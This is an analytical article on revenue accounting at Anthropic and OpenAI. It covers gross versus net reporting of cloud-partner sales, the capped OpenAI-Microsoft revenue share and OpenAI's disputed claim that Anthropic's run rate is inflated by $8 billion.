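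According to 龙, customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it (about $545 million), up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay in collecting this money could hurt its cash flow, even where it has a contract with the customer.

The 60% is weak evidence, though. It exceeds the clouds' 47% share of sales, but many of Anthropic's direct customers are subscribers, who typically pay in advance and so leave no bill outstanding. The $545 million isn't unusual either. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, and if 47% of that came through the clouds, they were handling about $350 million of sales a month. The $545 million would then be nearly seven weeks of sales, as expected if the clouds bill monthly and customers take a few weeks to pay. A principal can also hire an agent to collect money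 for it. And FASB dropped the risk of non-payment from its list of indicators in 2016, so even if Amazon bore the loss when a customer defaulted, that would not settle which company is the principal.

I find the division of profit a more serious difficulty for Anthropic.

 

If Amazon receives about half of the gross profit on each Bedrock sale, plus payment for the computing, a critic can question whether Anthropic obtains substantially all of the remaining benefits, as control requires. In the example with $40 of computing, Amazon ends up with $70 of the customer's $100 and Anthropic with $30. That arrangement resembles a joint business more than a shop selling someone else's goods for a commission.

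Anthropic can reasonably reply that it receives the benefit of the whole sale and then spends part of it on distribution, and that paying a distributor a lot doesn't give the distributor control. The voucher website in FASB's example keeps 30% of each sale and is still an agent. But this reply depends on Anthropic having control for other reasons, such as setting the price and being responsible for the service. It would be much weaker if a contract let the cloud company discount Claude at its own expense, or made the cloud company responsible to the customer when Claude failed.

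On the available evidence, Anthropic has the better argument for Bedrock. The critic's best points concern who found the customer, who handles the money and who earns the profit, but the accounting test depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. The argument is probably similar for Vertex AI. There is too little public information about Foundry's terms to judge.

The judgement also affects how dependent Anthropic appears on its partners. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. If Anthropic had treated Amazon and Google as its customers and reported net, the two would have accounted for about $1.8 billion of its $4.2 billion revenue, or 43%. At least one of them would therefore have accounted for more than a fifth. Under gross reporting, the customers are the businesses that use Claude, and investors have to look in the risk factors to find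 how much revenue comes through Amazon and Google, which also compete with Anthropic.

### What the US regulator has and hasn't said

Before the S-1 became public, Patience predicted that the choice between principal and agent would be a focus of the SEC's review. SEC staff read a company's draft filings, send questions in comment letters and can press for changes, as they did when Groupon cut its reported revenue by more than half.

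Anthropic's filings show no such change. In the confidential draft that Reuters obtained in September, Anthropic counted cloud sales in full and reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. It used the same method in the public S-1 of 26 October and reported $4.585 billion. Anthropic amended the S-1 on 2 November, but Rijo reports that the amendment updated the accounts and did not respond to comments from SEC staff. The annual accounts in an S-1 must pass an audit, so an outside auditor has accepted the gross method for 2025. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

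This is evidence that the method is acceptable, but it doesn't mean the SEC endorsed it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. SEC staff may have questioned the method and accepted Anthropic's answer, or they may not have raised it.

The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before it publishes its staff's comment letters and the company's replies, which would show whether staff asked about cloud sales. Anthropic listed its shares in the second half of November 2026, so any letters would come out in mid-December at the earliest, and none had appeared by the start of December. If staff did ask, Anthropic's reply would probably have to explain, for each partner, who sets the price and who is responsible to the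 customer. That information is still missing for Google and Microsoft.

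## OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

OpenAI reportedly owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue from nearly everything it sells, including ChatGPT subscriptions that Microsoft doesn't help sell. Microsoft is entitled to this share under the partnership agreement it made with OpenAI as an early investor.

### Sales that the 20% covers

The companies' announcements don't include the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. The Information reported that the original agreement entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, describes a 20% cut of sales of OpenAI products such as ChatGPT subscriptions.

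The share also covers sales that OpenAI makes with Microsoft's competitors. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their revenue-sharing arrangement "has always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

The main difference between Microsoft's share and a partner's cut is that OpenAI owes Microsoft no matter how the customer buys, so it can't avoid the payment by selling directly. Anthropic owes Amazon a distribution fee only on sales made through Amazon, so selling directly avoids the fee.

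OpenAI can also owe both Amazon and Microsoft a share of the same sale. Suppose Amazon sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and keeps a hypothetical $16. If Microsoft's 20% applies to the customer's full payment, OpenAI owes Microsoft $20 and keeps $64. If it applies only to the $84 that OpenAI receives, OpenAI owes Microsoft $16.80 and keeps $67.20. The companies haven't said which calculation they use.

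OpenAI reports its direct sales before deducting Microsoft's share, which is largely uncontroversial. Similarly, a publisher that owes an author a 20% royalty still reports the full price it receives for the book.

### How the terms changed

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. It has committed $13 billion and had provided $11.9 billion of that by mid-2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. A clause in the original partnership would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. AGI loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

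Before the two companies revised the deal, OpenAI told some shareholders that it expected to pay about 8% of its revenue to commercial partners, mainly Microsoft, by the end of the decade, down from just under 20% at the time. The Information calculated that OpenAI would keep over $50 billion more through 2030 as a result.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced no such reduction in their October 2025 agreement. The agreement accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI (2025) announced that the revenue share would remain until an independent panel of experts verified that it had achieved AGI, and that it would make the payments "over a longer period of time". The longer schedule helps OpenAI's cash flow but doesn't by itself reduce the total it owes.

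Tying the revenue share to AGI gave the two companies opposing interests. If the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI would no longer have owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. Because the panel had to verify the claim, OpenAI couldn't end the payments just by declaring that it had reached AGI.

On 27 April 2026, the companies amended their agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on the progress of OpenAI's technology. Under the terms both companies published (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026), the payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and contracts, reads this change as the end of the "until AGI" condition. The amendment also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI.

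| | Original deal | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 20%, as reported | No change announced | Same percentage |
| End of the share | 2030 | When experts verify AGI | 2030 |
| Total cap | None | None announced | Yes, reportedly $38 billion |

The amendment kept the same rate but capped the total OpenAI could pay and changed how long the payments could last. Microsoft gave up the chance of very large payments if OpenAI kept growing. In return, a technical breakthrough could no longer end the payments early.

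The amount of the cap is less certain than its existence, because neither company's announcement gives a figure. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the $38 billion to The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the arrangement.

### When OpenAI would reach the cap

At a 20% share, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reach the $38 billion cap once covered revenue totals $190 billion (38 ÷ 0.20). After that OpenAI owes nothing more, so it keeps more of its revenue, but its reported revenue doesn't change.

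OpenAI's effective rate is 20% if its total covered revenue while the cap applies is $190 billion or less. Above that, the rate is $38 billion divided by total covered revenue, so faster growth lowers it.

The table counts payments from the start of 2026 and spreads each year's revenue evenly over the year. The first row uses steady revenue of $40 billion a year. The other rows start from $30 billion in 2026, roughly OpenAI's target for the year according to *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the investment data firm PitchBook.

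| Revenue path | Revenue, 2026–2030 | 20% without a cap | OpenAI reaches the cap | Effective rate, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady $40 billion a year | $200 billion | $40 billion | End of September 2030 | 19% |
| $30 billion, growing 50% a year | $396 billion | $79 billion | June 2029 | 9.6% |
| $30 billion, growing 75% a year | $617 billion | $123 billion | February 2029 | 6.2% |
| $30 billion, doubling every year | $930 billion | $186 billion | End of October 2028 | 4.1% |

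If revenue stays at $40 billion a year, OpenAI reaches the cap only three months before the payments would have ended anyway, and saves $2 billion. If revenue grows 50% a year, OpenAI saves about $41 billion.

The effective rates in the table are five-year averages, and the rate in any single year can differ. With 50% growth, OpenAI pays the full 20% from 2026 to 2028, about 9% in 2029 and nothing in 2030. An investor would therefore see no benefit from the cap in the 2026 accounts, but a forecast for 2030 would show OpenAI keeping the 20% of revenue it would otherwise have paid Microsoft.

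Published estimates of the saving are at the high end. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives $97 billion through 2030. Rolfes gives $70–97 billion, based on OpenAI's projections, which put uncapped payments at $108–135 billion. At a 20% share, payments that large require $540–675 billion of revenue, about what the 75% row produces. The estimates are therefore reasonable if OpenAI meets its projections, but even without the cap, OpenAI would owe that money only after growing enormously.

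Rolfes also expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, but the same analysis projects revenue of roughly $62 billion for that year, which suggests a later date. If revenue rises from $30 billion in 2026 to about $43 billion in 2027 and $62 billion in 2028, OpenAI will have taken in about $148 billion from the start of 2025 through 2028. A fifth of that is just under $30 billion. OpenAI would then reach the cap in 2029, probably around the middle of the year.

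#### The date from which payments count

The announcements don't give a start date for the cap, so it could cover only payments on sales made after the April 2026 amendment, or earlier payments too. Rolfes's chart of cumulative payments begins in 2025, but this is a modelling choice and isn't evidence of the contract's terms.

Only a limited amount depends on whether earlier payments count toward the cap, because a fifth of OpenAI's combined revenue for 2024 and 2025 is about $3.4 billion, less than a tenth of the cap. If revenue stayed at $40 billion a year, counting those payments would bring forward the date OpenAI reaches the cap to about the end of April 2030. If only sales after 27 April 2026 counted, OpenAI would owe about $37.4 billion by the end of 2030 and never quite reach the cap. With 50% growth, it would reach the cap in April 2029 under the first assumption and July 2029 under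 the second.

The end date is also uncertain. The October 2025 agreement spread the payments over a longer period, and it is unclear from the April 2026 announcement whether that schedule still applies. If it does, OpenAI could owe the full $38 billion on its sales by 2029 and still be paying it in 2030. Reported costs depend more on when the sales occur than on when OpenAI pays Microsoft. Rolfes points to a larger unknown, which is whether the companies will agree on a new arrangement for the years after 2030.

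### The payment in OpenAI's accounts

The most detailed public figures are from OpenAI's audited statement for 2025. Zitron (2026) published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. The main totals match the newspaper's own reporting, which Stan (2026) summarises in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Stan adds that revenue beat OpenAI's internal target of $10 billion.

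OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The statement also shows how much of each type of cost OpenAI owed to Microsoft. The percentages in the last column, except for the total, are from *OpenAI, adding it up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

| Cost in 2025 | All suppliers | Microsoft | Microsoft's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
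| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

None of the published lines is labelled as the revenue share, but it is probably in cost of revenue, which covers the direct costs of what a company sells. A fifth of $13.07 billion is $2.61 billion, nearly five times what Microsoft received under sales and marketing, and the administrative line is smaller still. Research and development is large enough, but a payment that rises with each subscription sold is not a research cost, and Zitron believes that the Microsoft charges there are mostly for training models.

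If so, the $6.05 billion consisted of about $2.6 billion of revenue share and $3.4 billion of other charges, presumably for running models for customers. The split could be slightly different, because the 20% may not apply to everything OpenAI records as revenue. If it doesn't apply to the $303 million Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025, for example, the revenue share would be $61 million lower.

OpenAI kept about $10.5 billion of its 2025 revenue after deducting the $2.61 billion in payments to Microsoft. Reporting that lower figure as revenue would have raised its gross margin from 43% to 53%, because its gross profit would have stayed the same. The cuts Anthropic's partners take don't affect its gross profit, so the two companies' gross margins need adjusting before they can be compared.

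#### The estimate for 2026

The best estimate of what OpenAI will owe Microsoft for 2026 is about $6 billion, or 20% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI aims to take in. Rolfes reports first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion, and The Next Web's figure for the second quarter was $6.7 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft about $2.5 billion for the first half of the year.

To reach $30 billion, OpenAI needs to average $8.8 billion in revenue in each of the last two quarters. That is much more than $6.7 billion, but it is consistent with the run rate Axios reported of more than $40 billion a year, or over $10 billion a quarter. Missing the target by $2 billion would lower the payment by $400 million, so $6 billion is a fairly safe rough estimate of the payment if the 20% applies in full.

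Rolfes has a much lower estimate for the first quarter. In a chart note, Rolfes puts the effective rate at 5%, or about $0.3 billion, compared with $1.1 billion at the full 20%, and attributes the difference to the cap. The lower figure can't be what OpenAI owed for those months, because the companies signed the amendment on 27 April, after the quarter had ended, and it kept the percentage the same. The cap also doesn't lower the rate before OpenAI reaches it, which is years away.

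The 5% may be meant as an accounting charge that spreads the $38 billion across all the revenue OpenAI expects through 2030. Dividing $38 billion by that revenue, $540–675 billion, gives 6–7%, which is fairly close to 5%. Under that approach, OpenAI's reported expense would be well below what it owed Microsoft in the early years, and above it once the payments stopped. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI uses this approach. The same chart also shows the share below gross profit as a separate expense, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement. The full 20% is the better assumption for estimating retained revenue in 2026.

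### What Microsoft reports receiving

*Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) gives a much bigger number from Microsoft's filings: $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments, in the year to June 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft recorded about $10 billion from OpenAI in the following quarter, or 11% of its total revenue. That was more than Microsoft made that quarter from either Xbox or search and advertising.

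These totals combine the revenue share with what OpenAI pays for computing on Azure. CentrumXP describes the $24.1 billion the same way. If the $24.1 billion were all revenue share, OpenAI's revenue for the year would have been about $120 billion, several times the actual amount.

Microsoft reports a single total that combines OpenAI's revenue share payments with its spending on computing. A $10 billion quarter could include $2 billion of revenue share and $8 billion of computing, or $1 billion and $9 billion. To separate them, we have to estimate the revenue share from OpenAI's revenue and subtract it from the total.

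OpenAI took in about $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026. If about $8 billion of its 2025 revenue came in the second half of that year, which is plausible for a fast-growing company, its revenue for the year to June 2026 was a little over $20 billion. A fifth of that is about $4 billion, or roughly a sixth of what Microsoft recorded. Most of the other $20 billion or so that Microsoft recorded would be for computing.

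The estimate depends on the assumed 20% share, so it can't confirm that rate. Microsoft's total would also fit a share of 15% or 25% if the computing bill were slightly different.

Payments for computing must also account for most of the recent increase. Microsoft's receipts from OpenAI averaged $6 billion a quarter in the year to June, then rose to $10 billion. For the revenue share alone to have added that $4 billion, OpenAI's quarterly revenue would have had to be $20 billion above its average for the previous year. OpenAI's run rate of just over $40 billion a year is only about $10 billion a quarter.

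Computing is likely to make up an even larger share of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, more than six times the reported cap on the revenue share. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI could therefore keep rising after OpenAI reaches the cap, so a large total in a later filing wouldn't show that the revenue share had continued.

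It is also hard to separate revenue share from computing bills in the debts between the companies. OpenAI had liabilities to Microsoft of $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron, and Microsoft reported $6.0 billion due from OpenAI six months later. The increase could come from the longer payment schedule agreed in October 2025, or equally from unpaid computing bills, since $6.0 billion is only about three months of Microsoft's average receipts from OpenAI that year.

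The Information estimated that Microsoft had made more than $30 billion of revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending, more than double what it had invested. This figure is broader than the ones above because, as the headline indicates, it covers business built on OpenAI's technology as well as money from OpenAI itself. Some of it came from Microsoft's own customers, so the full figure can't be deducted from OpenAI's revenue.

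## How OpenAI counts sales of its models through Azure and other clouds

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers through Azure, and until April 2026 it paid OpenAI 20% of those sales. Over the same period, OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its own revenue. When a customer spent $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft kept $80 and paid OpenAI $20. *Anthropic's Revenue Math Comes Into Focus* (Muppidi, The Information, 2026) reported that OpenAI counted only the $20 as revenue.

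Microsoft reportedly also paid OpenAI about 20% of its income from the Bing search engine, which relies heavily on OpenAI's models, according to Villpress' *OpenAI Leaked Documents Reveal the Scale of Its Payments to Microsoft*. These payments have little bearing on the choice between gross and net reporting, because Bing earns its money mainly from advertisers, who buy ads from Microsoft, and OpenAI could hardly claim to be the principal in those sales.

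### Why OpenAI treated Microsoft as the seller

A person with knowledge of the relationship told Muppidi that OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal in Azure sales because Microsoft directly controls the Azure service and had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property.

The licence is probably a stronger reason than the exclusivity to treat Microsoft as the seller in Azure sales. It let Microsoft run OpenAI's models, build them into its own applications and sell access to them. This comes close to meeting the accounting test for a seller, which is whether a company can direct the use of a service before the customer gets it. OpenAI was like an author who receives a royalty from a publisher. The exclusivity matters less because Microsoft would control its own service even if other companies held the same rights.

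In a joint statement with OpenAI in February 2026, Microsoft described Azure as the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and a stateless one handles each request with no memory of earlier ones. Customers could buy these APIs from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI, and Azure hosted them in both cases. Since OpenAI still reports its direct sales in full, hosting can't be what makes Microsoft the principal in the sales it makes itself. The difference must come from the licence and from which company the customer bought from.

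Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the terms that would show who set Azure's prices for OpenAI's models. But Microsoft kept 80 cents of each dollar of sales and presumably paid for the computing out of it, so its profit depended on how much the models cost to run. That makes Microsoft look more like a seller paying a royalty than an agent earning a commission.

On Bedrock, by contrast, Anthropic is the named seller and pays for the computing. Anthropic regards its cloud partners as distributors that don't control delivery of its models, according to a person who spoke to Muppidi. These differences can justify why the two companies count cloud sales in opposite ways.

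OpenAI also regards net revenue as more accurate, according to Axios. That view has some merit for an investor who wants to know what a company keeps, but the accounting rules base the choice between gross and net revenue on control. OpenAI doesn't apply the same reasoning to its direct sales, which it reports before deducting Microsoft's share.

### What gross reporting would have added

Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Azure. Under OpenAI's method, those sales add $2 billion to its revenue. Under gross reporting, they would add $10 billion to revenue and $8 billion to expenses, leaving the same $2 billion. At any sales level, the two revenue figures differ by 80% of those sales, or four times what OpenAI receives.

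An $8 billion gap is also the top of the range in the best-known estimate. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, reported for Semafor on 10 April that gross reporting would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, citing a person familiar with the numbers. (OpenAI's accusation against Anthropic uses the same figure, but for Anthropic's revenue.)

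Three days earlier, a person with knowledge of OpenAI's finances had given The Information a much lower estimate, that contracts and accounting like Anthropic's would add "the low billions of dollars" to OpenAI's run rate (Muppidi, 2026, *Anthropic Has Nearly Beat a Year-End Revenue Goal, Projections Show*).

The two estimates put different companies ahead. OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion at the end of February, and Anthropic's was above $30 billion in early April. Adding $8 billion puts OpenAI at about $33 billion, and Albergotti concluded that Anthropic hadn't quite caught up. OpenAI stays behind if only $2 billion or $3 billion is added, and Muppidi concluded that Anthropic had probably passed it. OpenAI's figure was more than a month older than Anthropic's, which makes either ranking less certain.

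The two estimates can be checked against OpenAI's accounts, which show that Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If all of that was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales of its models, those sales were about $1.5 billion, and reporting them gross would have added $1.2 billion to OpenAI's revenue that year.

Those sales had surely grown by April 2026. On Microsoft's earnings call that month, chief executive Satya Nadella put the company's AI business at more than $37 billion a year, up 123% (Microsoft, 2026). If Azure sales of OpenAI's models grew at that pace from the middle of 2025, they would have reached roughly $2.8 billion a year by the end of March.

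| Basis for the estimate | Azure sales, per year | OpenAI's 20% | Added by gross reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's payments in 2025 | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Same, with 123% annual growth to March 2026 | $2.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Semafor's upper figure | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

The middle row fits The Information's "low billions". Azure sales would have had to be more than six times their 2025 level to reach Semafor's upper figure.

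According to a TechCrunch source whom Villpress cites, leaked payment records show what Microsoft received from OpenAI minus what Microsoft paid back. Villpress's figures imply that this was about $500 million in 2024. OpenAI's revenue that year was close to $4 billion, and a fifth of that is about $800 million. If Microsoft's payments to OpenAI explain the $300 million difference, Azure and Bing sales already came to about $1.5 billion in 2024, as much as the $303 million implies for 2025. Those sales very likely grew, so the $303 million may not be Microsoft's whole share. But late payment could also explain the difference. OpenAI's revenue was rising fast, so if it paid Microsoft a few months in arrears, its payments during 2024 would have been well below a fifth of that year's revenue.

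The low billions are therefore the better estimate. Semafor's $8 billion remains possible as a maximum, which is how Albergotti presented it.

### The end of Microsoft's payments in April 2026

Microsoft published terms of the amendment on 27 April 2026, stating that it "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI". The terms give no separate effective date, so 27 April is the best available date for the end of the revenue share, though Microsoft may still have owed OpenAI money for earlier sales.

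Other accounts agree that the payments ended. The Information reported that Microsoft no longer had to share 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. On Microsoft's earnings call two days after the announcement, an analyst asked how the amendment would affect financial forecasts. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that investors should treat OpenAI's intellectual property as royalty-free, "with the elimination of our rev share to them", according to Microsoft's transcript.

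Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the change as an exchange in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI for the ones it resells. According to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), OpenAI gave up some revenue for more flexibility.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much revenue it gave up. It would be $2 billion a year, or 8% of OpenAI's February run rate, on Semafor's upper figure, and about $600 million, or just over 2%, on the middle row of the table. The loss is too small to see in OpenAI's quarterly totals. The amendment came four weeks into the second quarter, so even a $2 billion annual share would have cost OpenAI only about $350 million by the end of June, while its revenue rose by about $1 billion that quarter.

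The effect on profit may be larger than those percentages. If Microsoft paid for the computing, OpenAI earned its 20 cents at almost no direct cost. At its 2025 gross margin of 43%, OpenAI would need about $4.7 billion of new direct sales to replace $2 billion of lost gross profit.

Under the amendment, OpenAI now receives nothing when a customer buys its models through Azure, so it has no revenue from those sales to report, whether gross or net. Adding $8 billion to a later OpenAI run rate to make it comparable with Anthropic's would therefore include money that belongs entirely to Microsoft. Azure sales would still count in a measure of customer spending on OpenAI's models, which is different from OpenAI's revenue.

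In September 2026, Axios, citing The Information, still described OpenAI as recording only its share of certain sales through partners like Microsoft. For Azure, that description fits the months before the amendment. It could still be true of another partner whose terms aren't public.

If customers leave Azure to buy from OpenAI, the amendment will raise OpenAI's reported revenue. A customer who moves $100 of spending from Azure to OpenAI's own API now adds $100 to OpenAI's revenue. Before the amendment, the same move would have added $80. OpenAI must then pay for the computing, and it owes Microsoft its 20% share until it reaches the cap.

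### How OpenAI's models reached Amazon Bedrock

Amazon had offered some OpenAI models on Bedrock since 2025, but only open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI noted this when it announced an earlier computing deal with Amazon. Microsoft's exclusive rights kept OpenAI's leading models off Bedrock. Those rights were to last until AGI under the October 2025 agreement that OpenAI announced.

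In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The two companies also planned what Amazon called a Stateful Runtime Environment, a service on Bedrock for building AI applications with OpenAI's models. A stateful service keeps information from one request to the next, whereas Azure's exclusivity covered stateless APIs. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a statement the same day that Azure would host any stateless requests arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon.

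Senior Microsoft executives worried that OpenAI's planned agent product on Amazon's cloud would break the exclusivity contract, The Information reported. OpenAI wanted wider access to Amazon's customers. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses on the platforms they already used, which for many meant Amazon's Bedrock, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leans on AWS Bedrock for the future of business AI adoption*.

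The April amendment let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. One day later, Amazon opened a limited preview on Bedrock of OpenAI's latest models, the coding tool Codex and a service for running AI agents, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). Amazon released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex more widely in June, and it later added the GPT-5.6 models (Amazon, 2026).

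### The undisclosed accounting for Bedrock sales

OpenAI still hasn't disclosed how it books its sales through Amazon, a question Muppidi described as "not yet clear" after examining its accounting in March 2026. OpenAI's approach to Azure sales is a poor guide because it relied on Microsoft having a licence and controlling its own service, and Amazon may have neither under its contract.

Amazon's public description doesn't establish whether Amazon is the seller or a contractor that hosts the models and collects the money. Amazon runs the models on Bedrock's own software, and customers can count what they spend on them towards the minimum they have promised to spend on Amazon's cloud, but both facts would fit either arrangement. Bedrock's prices match those OpenAI charges directly. That could mean that OpenAI sets them, which would support gross reporting, or that Amazon has chosen not to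 charge more.

Which company is the principal could also vary by product, since the accounting test applies to each service separately. OpenAI might be the principal when a customer only buys access to GPT-5.6, while Amazon might be the principal for an agent service that combines OpenAI's models with Amazon's own infrastructure.

The difference between gross and net revenue depends on Amazon's cut, which is also undisclosed. If Amazon sold $1 billion of OpenAI's models and kept 35 cents per dollar, about what Anthropic's partners received in the first half of 2026, OpenAI would report $1 billion gross or $650 million net. If Amazon instead had a licence on Microsoft's old terms, OpenAI would report only $200 million net. A prospectus for an OpenAI listing would normally have to describe how the company counts these sales. If Bedrock sales are large by then, Amazon's cut would matter as much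 as which company is treated as the principal.

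## OpenAI's claim that Anthropic overstates its revenue by $8 billion

On 12 April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's reported run rate of $30 billion was "inflated" by about $8 billion. The Verge and CNBC saw and reported on the memo. Without the $8 billion, Anthropic's run rate would have been about $22 billion, below OpenAI's, which Gizmodo put at about $24 billion.

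Dresser was right that Anthropic's revenue would be lower under net reporting. But the partners' cuts that Anthropic would have to subtract were probably between $2 billion and $5 billion a year at the time, well short of $8 billion.

### What OpenAI told its staff and investors

Dresser wrote that Anthropic uses an "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is". She was objecting to how Anthropic accounts for its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. The $8 billion figure came from OpenAI's own analysis, and OpenAI hasn't published the calculation. Morningstar said run rates are easy to criticize because private companies explain so little about how they calculate them.

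OpenAI was trying to win more business customers, and Dresser described demand since its February deal with Amazon as "frankly staggering", according to Quartz's summary of CNBC's report. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters later reported that Dresser's messages were meant to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth.

In June 2026, Reuters reported (in an article carried by Daily Sabah) that OpenAI had made the same argument to investors and employees, telling them that Anthropic's accounting overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters' sources, two people familiar with the matter, gave no exact figure, and a claim of "billions" is much easier to defend than one of $8 billion.

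Anthropic told Reuters that it follows established accounting practices and reports gross revenue, counting the whole sale, because it is the principal in these sales and its cloud partners are distribution channels. Its reply didn't address how much lower its revenue would be if it didn't count the whole sale.

### The partners' cut on a $30 billion run rate

The amount that net reporting would take off Anthropic's revenue depends on how much of that revenue comes through the clouds and how much of each dollar the partners take:

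reduction = revenue × clouds' share of revenue × partners' cut per dollar

In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If the percentage were the same for the $30 billion run rate, $14.1 billion would have come through the two companies. They would have kept about $2.3 billion, leaving Anthropic with a net run rate of about $27.7 billion.

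For their cut to reach $8 billion, the partners would have had to keep about 57 cents of each dollar (8 ÷ 14.1), three and a half times the 2025 rate.

OpenAI couldn't have done this calculation in April, because the 2025 figures only became public in September, when Reuters obtained Anthropic's draft prospectus. OpenAI had to estimate Anthropic's sales mix and contract terms, so a large error would not be surprising or evidence of bad faith.

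### How a different sales mix or higher fees would change the result

The 2025 figures are also an imperfect guide to April 2026. The table shows how much net reporting would reduce a $30 billion run rate under other assumptions.

| Clouds' share of revenue | Partners keep 16 cents | 25 cents | 35 cents | 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | $2.3 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion | $7.1 billion |
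| 60% | $2.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 75% | $3.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 100% | $4.8 billion | $7.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $15.0 billion |

A different sales mix can't explain the $8 billion by itself. At 16 cents per dollar, the reduction would be only $4.8 billion even if every customer bought Claude through a cloud partner. The mix also barely changed, and EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

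Fees had changed by the first half of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus implies that the partners then kept about 35 cents per dollar, if nearly all of its channel fees went to cloud companies. At that rate and a 48% share, net reporting would have lowered the run rate by about $5 billion. OpenAI's claim therefore fits the 2026 figures considerably better than the 2025 ones, although $8 billion is still 60% too high.

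The 35 cents is an average for six months, while a run rate announced in early April mostly reflects sales in March, when the partners could have been taking much more than the average. To take $8 billion of a $30 billion run rate, they would need 27% of revenue. If fees had been 27% of revenue throughout the first quarter, they would have come to about $1.3 billion of the $4.731 billion that Rijo reports for those months. That would leave about $1.5 billion of fees for the second quarter, or 13% of its much larger revenue, so the partners' share would have halved.

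Fees per dollar more likely rose during those months, because Anthropic was becoming more profitable and its deal with Amazon reportedly gives Amazon a share of the profit. If the partners still kept 16 cents of each dollar in the first quarter, they must have kept about 43 cents in the second to produce the six-month total. Even at 43 cents, the fees would reduce a $30 billion run rate by only $6.2 billion.

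The rate in March was therefore probably somewhere between 16 and 35 cents, which gives a reduction of roughly $2.3 billion to $5 billion.

### Applying OpenAI's Azure method to Anthropic

OpenAI may have applied its own method of counting revenue to Anthropic, rather than estimating the partners' cuts. When Dresser wrote the memo, OpenAI counted only 20 cents of each dollar that customers spent on its models through Azure, because that was what Microsoft paid it.

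On that basis, Anthropic would count $2.8 billion of its $14.1 billion in cloud sales, and its run rate would fall by $11.3 billion, to $18.7 billion. That reduction is $3.3 billion larger than OpenAI's $8 billion figure, while the high-fee estimate is smaller than that figure by about the same amount.

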